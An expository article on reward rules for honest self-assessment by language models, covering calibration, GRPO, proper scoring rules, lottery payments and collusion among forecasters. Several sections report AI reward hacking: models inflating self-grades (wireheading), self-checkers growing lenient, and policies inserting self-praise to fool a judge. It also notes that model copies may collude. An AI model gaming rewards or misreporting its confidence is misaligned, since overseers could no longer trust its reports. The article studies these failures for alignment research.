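# Scoring rules for honest self-assessment by AI models

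## Why a model's judgment of itself is hard to reward

A self-assessment is a model's report about its own output, such as how likely its answer is to be right. Developers train language models by rewarding some outputs more than others, so the honesty of a self-assessment depends partly on what they reward. Statisticians and economists have worked on a similar problem with human forecasters and survey respondents since 1950, and have developed three families of reward rules. Proper scoring rules reward a stated probability according to what then happens. Peer prediction rewards a report according to how well it predicts other people's reports. Under the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and a forecast of everyone else's answers, and answers that prove more common than the group forecast are rewarded. By 2026 researchers had tried all three as training rewards for language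 models.

Suppose a user asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers "1869, 80% confident". The answer is right, but we can't tell from this one exchange whether the 80% was honest, because a model that attaches 80% to every answer would have written the same thing. A reward for honest self-assessment would have to make the model state 80% only when that is its actual confidence.

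"Means it" needs a sense that someone can measure, and the usual one is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on eight of every ten days that carried an 80% forecast. The common measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts N answers by stated confidence into M bins (often ten), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the answers:

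$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 60 are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. But a model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence is useless for picking out the wrong answers. A model that gets everything wrong and always states 0% confidence also has an ECE of zero.

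### What the reward does in training

In reinforcement learning the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a rule that gives every possible output y a probability, given a prompt x. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights. Training samples outputs from the policy, a program or a second model assigns each one a number (the reward, R), and an update to the weights makes the better-paid outputs more probable. The aim is the highest average reward:

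$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)]$$

An instruction to be honest can shape the model's outputs at the start of training. After that, training strengthens or weakens the behavior depending on the reward it receives.

Many of the experiments on self-assessment use one particular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect on a given question. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of G answers to the same question instead. The advantage of answer i, the number that decides how strongly the update favors or disfavors it, is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

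$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If three of four answers are right and one is wrong, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers.

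Only differences within the group count. As Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, point out, adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages as they were. An honest confidence statement therefore has to earn more than the dishonest ones sampled beside it; a bonus that every answer collects has no effect. (The division by the standard deviation also introduces a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions on which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that nearly all or nearly none of the answers are right.)

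Reward hacking is producing outputs that raise the reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to simulate software environments, describes how a policy can learn to insert phrases praising its own output because the model judging it then gives a higher score.

### A reward for right answers only

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It works well for accuracy, but a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a one-in-ten guess therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. School tests that don't penalize wrong answers encourage guessing in the same way.

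This reward does not depend on the stated confidence. "1869, 80% confident" and "1869, 10% confident" both earn 1. Samples with the same answer earn the same reward whatever confidence they state, so on average the reward pushes the confidence figure neither up nor down, and the figure shifts only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) describes the likely result as an uninformative, overconfident constant.

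In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with the 0/1 reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They asked the trained model for its confidence only at test time. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more answers were right. The final ECE equals the model's error rate, as it would if the model claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Consistent with this, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly moved (53.3% before, 53.9% after), ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which again equals the error rate.

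### A reward equal to the model's own grade

A reward that ignores the model's self-assessment does not train it to be accurate, so one could include the self-assessment in the reward. The simplest way is to have the model grade its own answer between 0 and 1 and use that grade as the reward. The model then earns the most by giving every answer a 1, whatever its quality.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves this for a model that acts over many rounds. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task, and the word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. Suppose that the model can always give itself the top grade, which earns a reward of 1, and that honest work earns at most some $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1 on average. Future rewards are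 discounted by a factor γ per round. Inflating the grade every time is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one round and behaving optimally afterwards is worth at most $r_{\text{task}}$ + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − $r_{\text{task}}$, so inflating the grade is better however much the model values future rewards, and however skilled it is, unless its honest work always earns the top grade. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and grades itself accordingly gives up 0.2 per round.

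The proof identifies the best policy, and whether training finds it is an empirical matter. Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples and used REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than GRPO that compares each reward with a running average. There were three conditions:

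- **Control:** the model only did the task, and the external score was the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also graded itself, but the external score remained the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model graded itself under the same prompt as in Honest, and the grade was the reward.

With Llama on summarization, the Selfgrade reward reached about 0.95 while the external score was about 0.05. In Control, the reward and the external score were both about 0.20, so the self-graded model did worse at the task and also overrated its work. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average external score, reached about 0.92 on summarization and about 0.20 on film reviews under Selfgrade. Mistral learned arithmetic to an accuracy of 0.75 but still inflated its grades, so a model can learn a task and also receive reward it hasn't earned.

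The Honest condition is more instructive because it in effect rewards only correctness, and the model's self-assessment doesn't affect its reward. Inflation was near zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews, but still about 0.55 on summarization. Africa and Ting read this as baseline overconfidence. Some of it may come from the metric, since a good summary can share few words with the reference, and a model that grades it 0.7 for quality then counts as inflating. The gap between the two conditions, about 0.37 on summarization, is a better estimate of how much inflation was added by rewarding the grade. It comes from two small models and short runs, so its size deserves little weight, but its direction matches what the proof predicts.

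Larger training runs have since produced the same failure in less blatant forms. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model check its own responses against a list of requirements, answering yes or no to each, and used the share of yeses as the reward. Its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward rose. They attribute the drop to using the same weights to respond and to check. The reward rises whether the responses get better or the checker becomes more lenient, and nothing in the update favors the first over the second. When the checker was a frozen copy of the starting model, the score barely changed (73.8% after 200 steps). With a larger, separate model as the checker, it rose to 85.0% after 500 steps.

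A model's view of its own work can still be useful as a reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model according to the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own solution was correct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, almost as high as in a run that used the true answers. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade was part of the sampled output, so training reinforced high grades directly. In this experiment, training reinforced only the solution and the judgment shifted only as a side effect, which probably matters a great deal. With longer training, however, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four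 different models did not prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer on 1% of the prompts largely did.

### Three conditions for paying honest reports

The first thing a reward rule may need, as that 1% suggests, is someone who can check the outcome. When the outcome can be checked, a proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward for reporting an honest probability, whatever anyone else reports. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 mechanisms, recommends such rules wherever the truth is available. It adds that checking a random fraction of reports is enough to keep the incentive, provided reporters care only about their expected reward. But for many self-assessments, such as whether a summary was fair to its source, there is no answer key for checking even a fraction of the reports.

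Without a way to check reports, the payer can only compare them with one another. This works because people who look at the same thing have related private signals, meaning information that the reporter has and the payer lacks. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a survey in which the private signal is whether a respondent has AIDS. For a language model, the signal would be whatever in its computation bears on whether its answer is right.

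When a reward depends on other people's reports, the best report depends on what the others do. The most a designer can usually offer is an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own report. Lehmann describes a game that rewards two players when their labels for a picture match. If a player recognizes an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other player will, "lynx" is the better answer. If both write "lynx", neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, even though the designer never learns the more precise label.

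Honest reporting can also be an equilibrium, but it is rarely the only one. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that the other equilibria may reward reporters as much or more. According to *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), participants in experiments reached untruthful equilibria more often than the truthful one. Mechanisms of this kind therefore need reporters who do not coordinate. It is doubtful that copies of one language model meet this requirement, since they share their weights and a single training update changes them all.

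The remaining condition is that the reporter does not control the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that without this condition, the highest-scoring forecast generally differs from what the forecaster believes. A weather forecaster cannot make it rain, but a model that states its confidence in its own answer can make a forecast of 0% come true by getting the question wrong.

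## Scoring rules that pay for honest probabilities, from 1950

Proper scoring rules began in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, described how a forecaster could end up "playing the system" by forecasting something other than the weather he expected. This is tempting because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to play the system, and proposed one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

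The score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Brier counted the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large as those given here. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.095. Someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart and gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21, and someone who gave 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

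The score did not make the forecasters well calibrated. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained after only half of those that gave rain a chance of 80% or more. A score can give forecasters a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may still be wrong.

### What makes a rule proper

Suppose a reporter believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The reward is S(q, 1) if the event happens and S(q, 0) if it doesn't, so the reporter expects to receive

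$$\bar S(q;p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

The rule is proper if, for every belief p, reporting q = p maximizes the expected reward. It is strictly proper if q = p is always the only report that does.

As a reward, the Brier score has a minus sign: the reporter receives −(1 − q)² if the event happens and −q² if it doesn't. Multiplying out the expected reward gives

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

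The report appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and a false report lowers the score by exactly (q − p)² on average. The second term is the loss due to uncertainty, which remains even when the reporter is honest.

Other natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the reward is q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. A reporter who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, found the same flaw in a type of school test where students spread 100 points over the possible answers and earn the points they placed on the right one. The best strategy is to put all 100 points on the most likely answer, so the teacher learns no more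 than from an ordinary multiple-choice test.

Two other strictly proper rules appear often. The log score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The slope of its expected value, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. With more than two possible answers, according to Shuford and Brown, it is the only proper rule whose score depends solely on the probability given to the right answer and not on how the rest is spread. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the whole report:

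$$S(q,1) = \frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}, \qquad S(q,0) = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}}$$

If we draw the belief as an arrow (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow (q, 1 − q), the expected spherical score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. This expected score is highest when the arrows point the same way, which happens only when q = p.

The table shows how much expected reward a reporter with a belief of 0.7 loses by reporting something else.

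| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 |
| 1.0 | 0.090 | unlimited | 0.062 |

The three rules differ mainly in how they score claims made with near certainty. Under the log score, a wrong claim made with 100% confidence gets an infinite penalty, while the other two rules limit the penalty.

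### A convex curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper rules, and one construction yields all of them. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general characterization in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the theory in 2007. Gneiting and Raftery, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), an earlier version of that work, also give a rigorous form of a result that Savage published in 1971. For a yes-or-no event, apart from some technicalities about infinite scores, every proper rule has the form

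$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q)$$

where G is a convex function (one that never curves downward) and G′ is its slope. If G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper.

Substituting these two rewards into the expected reward shows why this works. A reporter who believes p and reports q expects G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). That is the height, at the point p, of the straight line that touches the curve at q. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the reporter does best by choosing the tangent that touches the curve at p itself, which means reporting p. The expected reward is then G(p), and the cost of any other report is the gap between curve and tangent:

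$$G(p) - \bigl[\,G(q) + (p-q)\,G'(q)\,\bigr]$$

For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). At a belief of 0.7, the curve is at −0.21. The tangent at 0.8 has a slope of 0.6 and passes through −0.22 at 0.7, so the gap is 0.01, as in the table.

The converse also holds. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, the honest reporter's expected reward at each p is the highest of these lines, so it is convex in p, because the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex.

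The curve also shows when a rule is proper but too weak to be useful. Suppose the reward is 1 if the outcome reported as more probable happens, and 0 otherwise. Then G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is two straight lines meeting at 0.5. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 maximizes their expected reward by reporting 0.7, but they would do equally well by reporting 0.51 or exaggerating to 0.99.

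Rescaling a proper score can also make it improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which measures a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For skill scores based on the Brier score, the benefit of gaming becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

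### A proper rule as a mixture of decisions

The convex curve guarantees honesty but does little to help choose among the many proper rules. M. J. Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) takes a more practical view of a score, as a measure of how much someone would lose by acting on the stated probability. The philosopher Levinstein explains this with a decision about an umbrella in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017).

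Suppose that carrying an umbrella brings a loss of 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry, and that leaving it at home brings a loss of 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is x, the average loss is 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so carrying it is better when x is above 0.4. The decision depends only on which side of 0.4 the forecast falls. Subtracting the unavoidable loss of 1 when it rains leaves a loss of 3 for getting wet and 2 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day. Dividing each by their total of 5 gives 0.6 and 0.4.

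In general, a decision with threshold t costs 1 − t if the reporter fails to act and the event happens, and t if the reporter acts and it doesn't. If we use this loss as a score, it is proper but not strictly proper, since every report on the same side of the threshold leads to the same action. But suppose the reporter doesn't know which decision will come up. Then we can add up the losses over all thresholds, giving each threshold a weight m(t) for how likely such a decision is and how much is at stake in it. A report of q leads to action at every threshold below q, so the losses are

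$$\text{if the event happens: } \int_q^1 (1-t)\,m(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{if not: } \int_0^q t\,m(t)\,dt$$

This total is a proper score for any choice of weights, and a strictly proper one if the weights are positive practically everywhere. Nearly every proper rule arises in this way. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score: the first integral is then (1 − q)² and the second is q². A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit towards 0 and 1, gives the log score. The spherical score puts most of its weight near 0.5. (When the convex curve is smooth, the weight at t is its second derivative, G″(t).)

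Choosing a rule therefore means deciding which decisions matter. In Levinstein's example of a house fire, the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% risk matters a great deal to someone buying insurance, which favors something like the log score. But hardly any decision depends on whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten million, and the log score still gives weight to that difference. For a model's confidence in its answers, the choice of rule depends on how users act on that confidence. If they only decide whether to check the answer, the rule should give most weight to the thresholds at which they would check. Tan, Lin and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), build training rewards for language models from a similar mixture, in which the decisions are whether to answer or abstain.

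### Small exaggerations are cheap

The mixture of decisions also explains why the penalty for reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 is so small. The exaggeration changes only the decisions with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8, which were close calls. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, wrongly acting loses 0.05 on average. Adding up these losses across thresholds from 0.7 to 0.8 and multiplying by the Brier score's weight of 2 gives 0.01.

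An outside stake can easily be larger than that. Suppose the reporter also gains 0.2 times whatever probability it states, perhaps because people prefer confident advice. Raising the report from 0.7 to 0.8 then adds 0.02 from the outside stake and loses 0.01 of the Brier reward. The total reward is −(q − 0.7)² + 0.2q plus a constant, which is highest at q = 0.8. With an outside gain of b per unit of stated probability, the best report is p + b/2 (up to the limit of 1), so even a tiny stake moves it a little. Making the Brier reward ten times larger shrinks the distortion in this example from 0.1 to 0.01 but doesn't remove it. When a language model's training reward combines a confidence score with something else that depends on the stated confidence, such as a grade for sounding helpful, the distortion depends on the relative weight of the two.

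The penalty is also hard to detect from a few outcomes. If the true probability is 0.7, a report of 0.8 scores better than the honest report by 0.05 in the 70% of cases where the event happens, and worse by 0.15 in the other 30%. The honest report therefore scores better by only 0.01 on average. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09, nine times the average penalty, so it takes about 84 independent outcomes for the average penalty to equal one standard error.

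### Students who supply their own answers

Shuford, Albert and Massengill applied proper scoring to school tests in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966). They called a scoring system "admissible" when students get the highest expected score if and only if they state their honest probabilities. They gave a method for generating a practically unlimited number of such systems for questions with two possible answers.

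The second half of their paper deals with tests in which the student writes both the answer and the confidence, as a language model does. A proper score alone is not enough here, because a student can get the best possible Brier score by deliberately writing a wrong answer and giving it 0%. Shuford and colleagues showed that a minor change to the scoring system solves this. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the student gets a fixed bonus if one of the supplied answers is correct, in addition to the score for the stated probabilities. The bonus gives the student a reason to supply good answers, and it doesn't change the incentive to state honest probabilities because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

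They also avoided the log score's infinite penalty by not letting students give any answer a probability below some floor. Shuford and Brown, who developed the method into a computerized test at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set the floor at 0.01. They scaled the score so that a student who divides the probability evenly gets zero. With two possible answers, the score then ranges from about +15 to −85, and a student who knows nothing but claims near-certainty loses 35 points on average. But the floor makes very small probabilities indistinguishable, because a student who thinks an answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance has to report one in a hundred. The floor also matters when the student, or a model, chooses the answer, because without a limit on the penalty no fixed bonus is large enough for every case. Damani and colleagues make this point about the log score as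 a training reward.

The method also changes the incentive to study. On a question with two possible answers, a student's expected score under ordinary marking rises in a straight line as the probability of the right answer goes from 0.5 to 1. Under the log score, it rises slowly at first and then faster, so students get less credit for partial knowledge and relatively more for mastery. Shuford and Brown regarded this as a stricter incentive to learn.

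### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem about proper rules is a statement about expected rewards, and it carries over to actual behavior only under certain conditions. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (2010), describe a gulf between the theoretical work on eliciting probabilities, which stresses its need for strong extra assumptions, and the equally large body of experiments. Two of them have already come up: someone must observe whether the event happened, and the report must not change its probability. A proper scoring rule needs three more:

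- The reporter tries to maximize the expected score.
- Nothing else the reporter cares about depends on the report.
- The reporter acts alone, and the reward doesn't depend on how others score. Savage pointed out that a student competing for a single prize will try to maximize the chance of coming first, which can call for different answers.

A reporter can fail to maximize the expected score without any wish to deceive, simply by disliking risk.

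### Risk aversion and payment in lottery tickets

Suppose an experimenter pays a forecaster one dollar minus the Brier score. A report of 0.7 then earns 91 cents if the event happens and 51 cents if it doesn't, while a report of 0.5 earns 75 cents either way. A forecaster who dislikes risk will move the report toward 0.5, giving up some expected money to bring the two payments closer together.

To see how far, let u(x) be the value the forecaster places on x dollars. The best report satisfies

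$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{u'(\text{payment if the event happens})}{u'(\text{payment if it does not})}$$

For someone who values every extra cent equally, the last fraction is 1 and the report is honest. A risk-averse person values an extra cent less when the payment is already large, so for beliefs above 0.5 the fraction is below 1 and the report is too low. If the value of money grows with its square root, a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.65, which a reader would take for a less confident belief.

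The standard repair is to reward forecasters with a chance of winning a prize. In Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), forecasters win a fixed prize if their error, measured by a loss function such as the Brier score, is smaller than a randomly drawn number, and a smaller prize otherwise. If the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of winning the larger prize is one minus the Brier score. A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 has a 79% chance of winning it with an honest report, 78% with a report of 0.8 and 75% with a report of 0.5. Attitudes to risk no longer matter because only two payments are possible, and anyone who prefers the larger one wants the best chance of getting it. The published version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, adds that the method can work even for people who do not maximize expected utility.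 In its experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probability under this rule.

Later evidence is less favorable. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson put the lottery method to two tests that they considered undemanding. In the first, telling people more about the incentives made them less honest. In the second, people chose directly among the available incentives, and most did not pick the option that the theory predicts. The false reports leaned toward the center, as they would under risk aversion, though the lottery is supposed to remove its influence.

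The working paper *Belief Elicitation* (2020) found that when people had transparent information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. Honesty was most common when the experimenters withheld the numbers describing the incentives. Danz and colleagues attribute the false reports to a biased perception of the incentives. Someone with a belief of 0.7, for example, could misjudge the effect of reporting 0.5 instead. That change raises the chance of winning from 51% to 75% if the event doesn't happen, and lowers it from 91% to 75% if it does. The gain looks larger than the loss unless one weights the two cases by their probabilities.

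*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, confirmed the pull toward the center. It used the data from the original experiments, so it supports the analysis but doesn't show that the effect would appear in a new group of people. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared lottery-style methods with simply asking people online, without paying them for accuracy. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, the theoretical advantages of the complex methods did not always lead to better data.

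The results of these experiments apply only partly to language models. Reinforcement learning aims to maximize average reward, so there is less reason to expect risk aversion, and training can change a model's reports even if the model doesn't understand the scoring formula. But the difference in reward between nearby reports is as small for a model as for a person, and training has to detect it from a limited number of right and wrong answers.

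## Forecasters who compete or collude, 2004 to 2024

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice for a forecaster who acts alone. With several forecasters this can fail, because they may agree on what to report or care more about beating each other than about their own scores.

Suppose one forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.2, another believes it is 0.8, and each one's loss is their Brier score. If both report honestly, one loses 0.04 and the other 0.64, so they lose 0.68 in total whether or not it rains. If both report 0.5, each loses 0.25 in either case, for a total of 0.50. Coordinating their reports therefore reduces their total loss by 0.18 without any new information about the weather.

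To find the general gain, let the beliefs be a and b, with mean m, and let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying out gives

$$(a-x)^2 + (b-x)^2 = 2(m-x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)^2$$

The left side is the pair's loss from honest reports, and the first term on the right is their loss if both report the mean. The gain is therefore half the squared difference in their beliefs, regardless of the weather. With more than two forecasters, the gain is the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the mean.

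The two forecasters still have to share the gain. The one who puts the chance of rain at 0.2 expects to lose 0.16 with an honest report and 0.25 with a report of 0.5, and so has no reason to join without compensation. They can solve this with a side bet in which this forecaster pays the other 0.30 if it rains and receives 0.30 if it doesn't. Each then ends up 0.09 better off than with honest reports, whether or not it rains.

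### Why every proper rule has this weakness

Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call this kind of collusion arbitrage because the colluders profit without risk. They proved that every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event allows it whenever the colluders disagree.

The convex curve behind a proper rule shows why. Each report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve, and the line's heights at probabilities 1 and 0 are the rewards if the event happens and if it doesn't. Averaging the lines for the colluders' honest reports gives another straight line, which lies strictly below the curve. If we slide this line up until it touches the curve, the point where it touches is the report the colluders should all make. The line moves up by the same amount everywhere, so their average reward rises by that amount in both outcomes.

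Under the Brier score, the colluders' shared report is the mean of their beliefs. Under the log score, it is the probability whose log-odds are the average of their log-odds. The pair with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 then gains about 0.45. Under the spherical score, two forecasters who believe 0.1 and 0.4 are sure to gain if both report 0.275, but not if both report their mean, 0.25.

When experts collude, the payer loses information as well as money. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of three experts who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Under the Brier score, any shared report between about 0.546 and 0.637 guarantees them a profit, so the payer can't infer their beliefs from the report. The payer also sees a consensus that doesn't exist and can't tell which expert is the most accurate. The damage is smaller if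 the payer only wants the average, since colluders who report their mean leave it unchanged.

The forecasters don't even need to know they are colluding. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each person what their honest forecast would have earned, submits the average in everyone's name, and keeps the difference.

Paying forecasters relative to each other only partly prevents this. Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004) proposes paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. (GRPO subtracts a group mean in a similar way.) A forecaster acting alone still does best by reporting honestly, because their report doesn't affect the average that is subtracted. The payments always add up to zero, so the whole group can't profit together. But if two of four forecasters believe 0.2 and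 0.8 and both report 0.5, they still gain 0.12 in total, at the expense of the other two. Chun and Shachter proved that any coalition of at least two forecasters who disagree can profit in this way unless it includes everyone. They left open whether any strictly proper payment could prevent arbitrage, but thought it unlikely.

### Payments that colluders cannot exploit

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found a partial solution. Let n be the number of forecasters, $q_i$ the report of forecaster i, and T the sum of all reports minus n/2. For an even number k, forecaster i receives

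$$T^k + k\,(x - q_i)\,T^{k-1}$$

This is strictly proper for each forecaster. A coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its reports. If k is large enough, a higher sum raises that total when the event happens and lowers it when the event doesn't, so no change in the sum can help in both cases. Moving to the average doesn't change the sum.

The result holds only if every report is at least ε away from 0 and 1 and k exceeds (n + 2)/(2ε). For five forecasters whose reports can range from 0.1 to 0.9, k must be above 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³. The payer can scale all payments down, but then forecasters whose average report is near 0.5 receive almost nothing whatever they report, so they have little reason to be honest.

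They also considered rules that are not strictly proper. Among those that score each forecaster separately, only rules that offer at most two different pairs of payments are safe from arbitrage, such as the weak rule that pays 1 for being on the right side of 0.5. Another rule pays everyone the score of the median report. An honest report is then never worse than a false one, and is better whenever it affects the median, but a careless forecaster earns as much as a good one.

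Neyman and Roughgarden then found a strictly proper payment that rules out arbitrage without restricting the reports. Scaled to match the Brier score used here, forecaster i receives

$$-(q_i - x)^2 + (n-1)^2\,(\bar q_{-i} - x)^2 + c\,r_{-i}$$

Here $\bar q_{-i}$ is the average of the other forecasters' reports, and $r_{-i}$ is the probability this average gave to the actual outcome. The constant c must be either negative or at least 2(n − 1)². The first term is the forecaster's own Brier reward. The second rewards the forecaster for the others' errors, weighted so that a coalition's total depends only on its average report. The last term ensures that any change in that average lowers the coalition's total in at least one outcome.

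If a third forecaster, who isn't colluding, reports 0.5 and c is −0.1, the pair with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 receives the same total, 1.40, whether both report honestly or both report 0.5, so colluding this way no longer gains them the earlier 0.18.

The repair has a drawback that grows with the number of forecasters. With ten, the others' errors carry a weight of 81, so noise from the other nine can easily hide a forecaster's own accuracy.

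The more serious problem is that the proof rules out only guaranteed gains, so colluders can still agree on a lie that raises their average payment. Suppose everyone believes the probability is 0.5 under the same three-person rule. Honest reports earn each of them 0.70. If all three report 1 instead, each receives −0.1 if the event happens and 3 if it doesn't, which is 1.45 on average. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's doctoral thesis, gives a more extreme example, in which everyone is certain of the outcome and honest reports earn the group close to the lowest payment possible. The thesis leaves open whether a strictly proper payment can also rule out gains on average.

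Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to have found a method that removes the expected gain from collusion. It pairs forecasters at random and pays each one their own score minus their partner's. But the proof considers only collusion within a pair, and it leaves out side payments. Suppose again that two of four forecasters believe 0.2 and 0.8 and both report 0.5. Two times out of three, each is paired with an outsider, and together they gain 0.18. When they are paired with each other, they lose nothing, so they still gain on average by colluding.

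### When only the best score wins

Competing forecasters can also misreport their beliefs without colluding. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler found that forecasters who care both about their own score and about beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1.

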